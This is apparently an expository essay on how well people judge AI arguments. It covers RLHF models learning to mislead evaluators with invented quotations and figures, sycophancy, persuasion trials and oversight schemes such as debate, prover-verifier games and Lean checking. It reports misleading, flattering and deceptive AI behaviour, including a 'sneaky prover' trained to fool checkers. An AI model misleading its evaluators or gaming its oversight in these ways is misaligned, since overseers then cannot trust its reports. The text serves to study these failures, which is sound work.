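Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared people's judgements of models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In one task, a model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people then had three minutes with the passage to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct decisions.

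The researchers trained the reading model with two different reward models. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because the students also relied on a few simple tests. The last two columns of the table cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
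|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct than before training. With the first reward model, people misjudged 58.5% of the trained model's answers, more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

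Before training, the model's bad arguments were often easy to recognize. One began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, the model argued more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. In an argument about funding for open-access journals, which are free to read, it wrongly claimed that publishers would end up with more money, and made up a quotation with figures for the benefit to the British and American economies. An evaluator gave these figures as a reason for agreeing, although even real figures about national economies would not have shown that publishers' income would rise. Other arguments contained causal fallacies that were harder to spot than those in the untrained model's arguments.

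Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found a serious problem with these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. The training code cut the passages short, and in about 87% of cases what was left didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was never given the passage. A model trained this way can't learn to be right, so it can only earn a higher score by sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

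They then restored the full passages, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They did this for only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the experiment with people. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was part of the design, since real raters often can't check a long text either.

That is a fair description of many raters, but the critique still undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. It weakens the finding about people less, because the evaluators had the passage and still accepted many more wrong answers from a model that had learned to argue without knowing the facts. The passages were about 5,000 tokens long, too long for most people to read in three minutes, so the evaluators had to rely partly on the argument.

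The programming task has a milder version of the same problem. The code cut about a third of the problem descriptions short and limited the programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But the way these programs fooled people is still informative. Some passed every test a student wrote but failed the full set. Passing a few tests is normally decent evidence that a program works, but it is much weaker when the model has learned only to pass simple tests.

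### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to win approval in unwanted ways, for example by agreeing with a user who is wrong. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

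To see whether raters encourage this, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic. GPT-4 labelled the differences within each pair, such as which answer was more truthful and which fitted the user's beliefs better. Fitting the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose. The effect was small, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. People also favoured truthful answers.

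In another test, a user stated one of 266 misconceptions. Raters chose between an answer that explained the mistake and one that agreed convincingly. To find convincing answers, the researchers had a model write 4,096 candidates for each misconception and used a reward model to pick the best. Raters mostly preferred the true explanation, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the false answer higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions.

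The raters in this test were judging answers to other people's misconceptions, so the false answers weren't flattering them. Some raters may have shared the misconception. Others probably couldn't tell which argument was better, because the researchers had told them not to look anything up. Any judge who lacks the relevant facts could make this mistake, but flattery works only on a listener who cares about having been right.

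The evidence that RLHF causes sycophancy is mixed. Some forms of sycophancy increased while Anthropic was training Claude 2 with RLHF, but the model was already sycophantic when that training began. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined the question using three datasets of human preferences, including the one Sharma and colleagues had used. On average, people chose the more validating answer slightly more often, but many pairs were tied, and the preference was often strongest where agreeing with the user was appropriate. So raters don't consistently reward flattery, though they may reward it on certain topics or with certain users. The same paper cites work by Cheng and colleagues in which people preferred and trusted sycophantic advice about their own relationships, and vanity is a more plausible explanation for that result.

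Users who rate their own conversations may therefore be worse judges than people paid to rate strangers' conversations. Chandna and colleagues stress this distinction. They accept that commercial systems have learned to mislead people, but attribute this to training on users' feedback. Sycophancy has also caused trouble outside experiments, and in 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because of it. This case shows that a sycophantic model can get past a leading developer's checks, though not how common the problem is.

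### Confident answers and long ones

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used hidden instructions to make models write either authoritatively or cautiously. They had online workers mark errors in the answers, and they themselves checked 300 answers for each type of error. The workers missed more factual errors when the answer sounded assertive. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. Across all the answers, the correlation between how assertive people found an answer and how highly they rated it was 0.68. The researchers knew what they were testing, so their own checks may not have been impartial.

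People's overall impression of an answer also affected how they judged particular faults. When workers saw an answer that belonged to a different question, they were more likely to mark it as factually wrong and self-contradictory, even though neither fault depends on the question. Presumably they had already decided that the answer was bad, and this led them to mark faults in it.

The researchers found fewer factual errors in answers written with long words and technical terms than in simpler ones, though the workers reported about as many in both. People may therefore have some reason to trust technical language, at least from these models.

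People also use an explanation's length as a cue. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people read models' answers to exam and trivia questions and estimated the chance that each was correct. Some saw a long explanation, some a short one, and some only a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". For GPT-3.5, the three versions were typically 115, 34 and 9 words long. The longer the explanation, the more confident people were that the answer was right.

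Longer explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this by how often a person rated a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation. The probabilities that the models assigned to their answers scored about 0.75 to 0.78, so those probabilities contained useful information about the models' reliability that was missing from the explanations.

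People did respond sensibly to words. The phrase "I am not sure" lowered their confidence a good deal, which helps if the model uses it when it is likely to be wrong. But *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that current models are overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. A reader who takes a model's stated confidence at face value will tend to trust the model too much on the questions that are hardest to check.

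That study retests the models but not the people who read their output. The experiments on tone and length used models from 2024 or earlier. A confident tone probably still impresses people, but a long explanation from a current model might give a careful reader more to judge it by.

### Chatbots against champions

Ratings show what people approve of, which may differ from what changes their minds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured changes of mind. Almost 77,000 British adults took part. The researchers told 19 language models to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

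The researchers gave the models eight strategies. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which means appealing to values the listener already holds, did worse than the plain instruction. Tailoring the message to the individual added less than one point.

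The researchers also trained a reward model to predict how far each reply would shift the listener's opinion, whereas RLHF's reward model predicts approval. They used it to choose the best of at least 12 candidate replies, which raised the persuasive effect of two freely available models by 2.3 points on average. But the training and prompting that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

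In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with competitive debaters and with canvassers from a professional fundraising firm. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The listeners didn't know whether they were chatting with a person or a machine.

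| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's shift was larger by |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters' coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The coaching didn't make them reliably more persuasive.

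The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters, and it made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained only 75%. These are correlations between a small number of groups, but the experiment that slowed the AI down also suggests that making more claims is more persuasive.

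The listeners were poor at detecting falsehoods. Their sense that the other party had lied or made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of false claims in the conversation. They also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

In another experiment, the canvassers and an AI system asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised over £800,000. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The canvassers had to type, which may not be how they work best.

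When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about politics, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

### Fallacies, ordinary cues and true facts

Little of this persuasion relied on the fallacies that textbooks list. The causal fallacies in the reading task did, and the figures about national economies may have, since offering irrelevant evidence is a long-recognized fallacy. An authoritative tone resembles Locke's appeal to modesty because it can discourage a listener from objecting. Most of the other effects came from ordinary signs of a good answer, such as length, detail, consistency and plenty of facts.

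These signs are more reliable when a person is writing. Someone who can produce thirty relevant facts about housing policy has usually studied it, and lying fluently takes effort. A language model can produce as much detail almost instantly, with or without good evidence. People may therefore be applying a rule they learned from human speakers to a source it doesn't fit. If so, they should become less impressed as they gain experience with AI. There is little sign of this yet. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a study in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. But a label only tells people where a message came from, and they may need practice to learn how much that matters.

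Bayes' theorem shows why many true claims can mislead. Suppose a listener starts with even odds on a policy, and each claim is 1.2 times as likely to be true if the policy is good. If the claims were independent and nobody had selected them, 12 of them would raise the odds to about 9:1, and 37 would raise them to about 850:1. But an advocate who can find 37 true claims for either side would have found them whichever side was right. The number of claims is then no evidence, although individual claims may be. Real listeners moved by only about 13 points out of 100, so they must have discounted most of what they heard, but apparently not enough to ignore the difference between 12 claims and 37.

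A listener who is persuaded by invented facts may still be reasoning well. It is reasonable to conclude that a policy works from a statistic showing that it does, and the mistake is believing the statistic. Any kind of mind with 14 minutes and no way to check 37 claims will be exposed to this mistake, but a listener with instant access to reliable records wouldn't be. Mercier and Sperber's theory that people examine other people's arguments carefully is more plausible for faulty reasoning than for false premises, because a listener can notice a bad inference without consulting anything outside the conversation.

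People's readiness to be moved by factual claims can also leave them better informed, or worse informed if the claims are false. Hackenburg and colleagues cite two trials by Costello and colleagues on conspiracy theories. In the first, published in 2024, conversations with an AI system lastingly reduced people's belief in conspiracies, and providing information seems to have helped. In the second, from 2026, language models persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs. In Hackenburg and colleagues' own trials, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate, but accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

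## Designing AI systems whose reasoning people will judge

The listeners in Hackenburg and colleagues' trials heard only one side of each issue, from a speaker who was trying to win. A second speaker who gained by exposing the first one's mistakes might have protected them. This is the idea behind debate, one of several designs meant to let people judge the reasoning of AI systems that know more than they do. Every such design leaves part of the job to people and assumes they can do it well.

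### Two debaters and a judge

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game in which two AI systems answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". It assumes that people who would miss a mistake on their own will recognise it once the other system points it out.

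One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,500 primes below a million. The right number is 78,498, but the judge can't count them all. Alice has to say how many are in each half of the range. Her two counts must add up to her total, so at least one of them is false. Bob picks a false one, and Alice has to split that half the same way. After 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

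The judge's hardest task is adding and testing one number, although the full argument covers a million. Irving and colleagues show that if both sides play perfectly, a judge who can make only quick checks could settle any problem in a very large class called PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

Questions about restaurants or immigration policy don't divide so neatly, and *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) points out that a compelling lie may beat the correct answer. One problem is that the judge can take in only a limited number of arguments. If there are twenty equally good reasons for a policy and five against it, but each side has time to present only five, the two sides will seem tied.

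Irving and colleagues tried the game on pictures of handwritten digits, with a neural network as the judge. The judge could identify 59.4% of the digits from six randomly chosen pixels. In the debate, two programs that could see the whole picture each named a digit, then took turns revealing three pixels each to the judge. The honest program beat every possible lie on 88.9% of the pictures. If the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance, the honest program won on only 74.4%, so it helps to make debaters commit to an answer first.

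With random pixels, the judge made many kinds of mistake, but in the debates most successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The rules let the programs reveal only pixels with ink on them, so an honest program couldn't prove that a 5 wasn't an 8 by showing the blank space where the rest of the 8 would be. A liar will look for any weakness in the judge or the rules, so a judge's average error rate can be a poor guide to how often a good liar would win.

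### What debate has done for judges

Most later tests use reading-comprehension questions about long passages. The debaters can read the passage, but the judge typically sees only what they quote. In the earliest of these tests, people filled every role and the debaters had one or two turns each. Debate didn't significantly improve the judges' accuracy. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) also used human debaters, but got a better result by letting the judge talk to them between turns. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), debate stopped helping when GPT-4 replaced those debaters.

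Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters, choosing the best of several candidate arguments each time, with weaker models and people as judges. Kenton and colleagues (2024) also tested questions where the judge had the same information as the debaters, and on these, debate did not significantly beat asking the weaker model for an answer. Another experiment that year trained debaters against each other, which raised the judge's accuracy by about 4%. These models are all old, and better debaters may find better objections. Still, much of the benefit in these experiments seems to come from giving the judge facts that only the debaters had.

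Debate experiments in which the judge hasn't read the passage are a limited test of whether debate protects people from fallacies. The judge lacks facts but can reason as well as ever, while people can fall for a fallacy even when they have all the facts.

Tversky and Kahneman's students saw a valid argument and a bad one side by side, much like a judge in a debate after each side has had one turn. Most of them preferred the bad argument about Linda but the valid one about the dice, so the honest side would have lost the debate about Linda and won the one about the dice. With another turn, it might have won the Linda debate too by asking the judge how many of a hundred women like Linda are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers, which usually prevents the error.

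Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias too. A debate follows only one line of argument, which may depend on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. If the judge is wrong about that premise, the honest debater may have no chance to correct the mistake. They suggest choosing better judges, training them, taking a majority vote and finding out which questions people judge badly. Any of these might help, but a vote only helps if most judges would get the question right.

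### A flaw that neither side can find

Bob could always find a false count in the argument about primes. Suppose instead that Alice presents an argument with 100 steps, one of which is wrong, and neither of them can work out which. Bob may be sure that the conclusion is false, but the game requires him to point to a false step. If he guesses, he has a 1 in 100 chance of being right, so Alice will nearly always win. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Even a judge who never committed a fallacy would face this problem, because nobody can show the judge the mistake.

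*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) changes Bob's task from finding the bad step to estimating the probability that each step is right. In this example he could say 99% for every step, meaning he expects about one mistake in the hundred. To beat him, Alice would have to show that he has misjudged a particular step, and she can't do that if she can't identify the flawed step either.

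The change makes things harder for an honest debater with a long argument. If 100 independent steps each have a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is only 37%. An honest Alice therefore needs to either remove the doubts about individual steps or find an argument that still works if a few of them fail. The paper's proof covers idealised debaters with limited computing power, and doesn't establish whether people can judge such a debate.

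### Solutions written for a weaker checker

A system could also learn to write solutions that are easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, call this property legibility and train for it with three kinds of model:

- a small *verifier*, which learns to predict whether a solution is correct
- a *helpful prover*, which earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts
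- a *sneaky prover*, which earns a reward for wrong solutions that fool the verifier

The training runs in repeated rounds, so the verifier has to handle new tricks. In ordinary RLHF, a convincing wrong answer can get as much reward as a convincing right one, but here the helpful prover gets no reward for a wrong answer. This method only works on training problems with known answers.

The method assumes that a solution a small model can check will also be easier for a person to check. Kirchner and colleagues tested this with people who had limited time. As the models' training went on, people became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's.

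People benefited from solutions written for a small verifier model, so such a model can stand in for a hurried reader to some extent. But wrong solutions designed to fool the verifier also fooled people more often, which suggests that the two share some weaknesses. The verifier had learned from human text, so this result doesn't show that every limited reasoner has those weaknesses. A developer who trained a sneaky prover would have to make sure that nobody mistook it for the helpful one.

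A model trained to be both correct and easy to check tends to solve fewer problems than one trained only to be correct. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid this "legibility tax" by dividing the work between two models. One solves the problem and stays fixed during training. The other, the translator, learns to rewrite the solution in a form that a verifier can check. The paper reports clearer solutions with no loss of accuracy, but leaves tests on people for future work. It also suggests that part of the tax in earlier work may have come from the experimental setup, because the models had no chance to think before writing their solutions.

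### Letting a computer check the steps

Lean is a programming language in which people can write mathematical proofs. A computer then checks that every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier steps. Neither a confident tone nor a reader's wish to believe the conclusion affects this check. The method assumes that people are unreliable at checking long proofs but can tell whether a formal statement matches what they meant.

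On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they cover 372 groups of related results and came from about 4,000 problems. Only about 42% of the main results had proofs in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (late November 2026).

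The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised fourteen others. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the problems, whereas Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found them. Lean would not have accepted a proof that depended on a wrong sign.

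Readers therefore still have to judge most of the collection themselves. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician and Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, number theory. He thought seven were relevant, and only one of those had a proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

Even with a Lean proof, someone has to check what it proves. Suppose you want to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, a famous unsolved problem, but the code defines "prime" so loosely that every odd number counts. The proof is then easy, because any even number is 1 plus an odd number. Lean would accept it, but it would tell you nothing about primes. Checking the formal statement is still much less work than checking the proof. For ten results that OpenAI released in August 2026, a reader checking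 the translation into Lean has twelve formal statements to read instead of 249 pages, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*.

The written proof needs a separate check, because it may not match the one in Lean. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a bad proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claimed that neither factor could be negative. Both claims are wrong, since at x = 0 the factor x − 1 is −1, and the product is −1 while the original expression is 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

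Bastounis and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. At one step, the estimate in the paper is stronger than the one the Lean code proves, and at another, the code proves a different estimate by a different method. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI has replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

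Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program could translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving all the ambiguities is harder than any problem a computer can solve. A mathematician can still compare a particular theorem with its translation. That comparison is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but anyone who wants to learn from the written proof, or use one of its intermediate results elsewhere, has to check the text of the proof as well.

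Formal proof also leaves out two things people often want, understanding and help with everyday questions. Infobae reports that a colleague of the mathematician Melissa Lee couldn't follow the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) describes the recommendations of an independent advisory group of mathematicians, which asks for formal proofs where possible but insists that people still need to understand the results. As for everyday questions, nobody knows how to write "this is the better immigration policy" in Lean, so people will have to weigh informal arguments about it.

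### Two judges who miss the same things

A developer could ask a person and a machine to check each argument, and reject it if either objects. How much this helps depends on whether they miss the same errors. If each misses a share p of all errors, and the correlation between their misses is r, then

share that both miss = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

If each misses 20% of errors, this is 0.04 + 0.16r. The table shows what happens to 1,000 errors, of which the person misses 200.

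| Correlation between misses | Errors the machine catches out of those 200 | Errors that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 160 | 40 (4%) |
| 0.5 | 80 | 120 (12%) |
| 1 (fully shared) | 0 | 200 (20%) |

At a correlation of 0.5, the two judges together let through three times as many errors as independent judges would. Testing each judge alone wouldn't reveal this, because each would still miss 20% of the errors.

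How much a machine can help people catch a fallacy therefore depends on where the fallacy comes from. If an error comes from how human brains work, a machine without that weakness could catch it. The machine would be much less help with an error that any limited reasoner makes, or one that it learned from human writing. Some errors sway only machines, which is a reason to keep a person involved. A person and a model may also make a better pair than two models, because models found similar ARC puzzles hard, while the puzzles people found hard were different.

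Adding a second judge also raises more false alarms. If each judge independently objects to 10% of sound arguments, at least one will object to 19% of them (1 − 0.9²).

These figures assume that the errors stay the same, but training a system to satisfy both judges can change them. The system gets no reward for an error that either judge catches, so training favours the kinds that both miss. Something similar happened with the sneaky prover. Two judges that let through 4% of errors in a test could let through far more once a system has been trained against them, unless the developer keeps looking for new mistakes and retraining the machine.

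Adding human judges can make a verdict less accurate as well as more accurate. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell mention Condorcet's jury theorem, which states that a majority vote of independent judges is more accurate than a single judge if each is right more than half the time, and less accurate if each is right less than half the time. If each of three judges is right 80% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time. But only 35% of Tversky and Kahneman's students preferred the valid argument about Linda. A majority of three such students would prefer it only 28% of the time, and larger groups would do worse. Discussion could help more than voting, as it does with the bat-and-ball problem, if someone in the group can explain the right answer.

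### Convincing reasons and the reasons used

A system that has reached an answer can present the steps it used or a different argument that people find easier to accept. For a mathematical proof, the difference may not matter. Mathematicians seldom publish their false starts, and a proof's validity doesn't depend on how its author found it. OpenAI released abridged summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the 372 groups of results, but a reader can check a proof without a summary.

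Whether an AI system's stated reasons are its real ones matters much more when the reader can't check the conclusion. Irving and Askell describe an experiment in which researchers answered job advertisements with about 5,000 CVs, randomly gave them names that sounded either White or African American, and found that the name changed the chance of a reply. An AI system that had picked up this prejudice could reject an applicant because of his name and then write a persuasive paragraph about his lack of experience. Every sentence in that paragraph could be true, and the employer would still have no warning that the system would accept someone equally inexperienced with a different name.

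People also give reasons they didn't use, as did the participants who accepted an expert's answer about two lines and then defended it by how the lines looked. But listeners know roughly how other people come to believe things, so they can often guess the real reason. They know less about how a machine reaches its answers, so its real reason is harder to guess.

A system's steps may be useless to a reader who can't follow them. A translator model is a reasonable compromise, but it should carry over the solver's mistakes. When GPT-6 Astra replaced the wrong factors with the right ones, it helped someone who wanted to know whether the statement was true, but misled someone who wanted to know whether to trust whoever wrote the original proof. A system could instead give the readable argument, label it as a reconstruction, and keep the original working for anyone who needs to investigate.

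An explanation can be convincing without being at fault, if it convinces people mainly of right answers. Suppose half of a system's answers are right. One style of explanation persuades readers of 90% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones, so 60% of the answers they accept are right. A plainer style persuades them of 80% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, so 80% of the answers they accept are right. A developer who measured only how often readers agreed would choose the first style. To choose well, the developer also has to show readers wrong answers in each style and measure how often they accept them.

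### The case for testing the judges

Irving and Askell argue that finding out how well people judge such arguments takes experiments on people, and that AI researchers need social scientists to run them. They expect debate to amplify the judge's tendencies, good or bad. A judge who is willing to correct a bias when someone points it out will reach better answers than they could alone. If the judge instead welcomes arguments for what they already believe, debaters will win by supplying those arguments. Irving and Askell suspect that a threshold of ability separates these two outcomes, but they don't know which side of it people are on.

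In 2019, AI systems couldn't debate in ordinary language, so "AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" proposed experiments with people as the debaters. Experimenters can now use AI debaters, but they still need human judges. They also need questions with known answers that the judge doesn't know, believable false answers, and practised debaters. Without practice, honest debaters might win only because their opponents haven't learned to lie well.

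In one of the researchers' own informal trials, a debate failed for a reason that no theory of debate mentions. Two people debated a question in theoretical computer science in front of a layperson, who misunderstood the question and chose the liar. The honest debater didn't know about the misunderstanding and so never corrected it. In a second debate, a judge could ask questions throughout.

They also hope that some people will be unusually good judges. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found amateurs who forecast world events better than many professionals and stayed better for years. Brief training also improved ordinary forecasters' accuracy for at least a year. Judging arguments might be a similar skill, in which case developers could select and train people for it instead of relying on whoever is available.

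Irving and Askell call the threshold an intuition and grant that it could vary greatly between questions. The Linda and dice problems suggest that it does. A judge's score on one set of questions may therefore be a poor predictor of their score on another, and experimenters often don't know the answers to the questions on which people most want AI advice.
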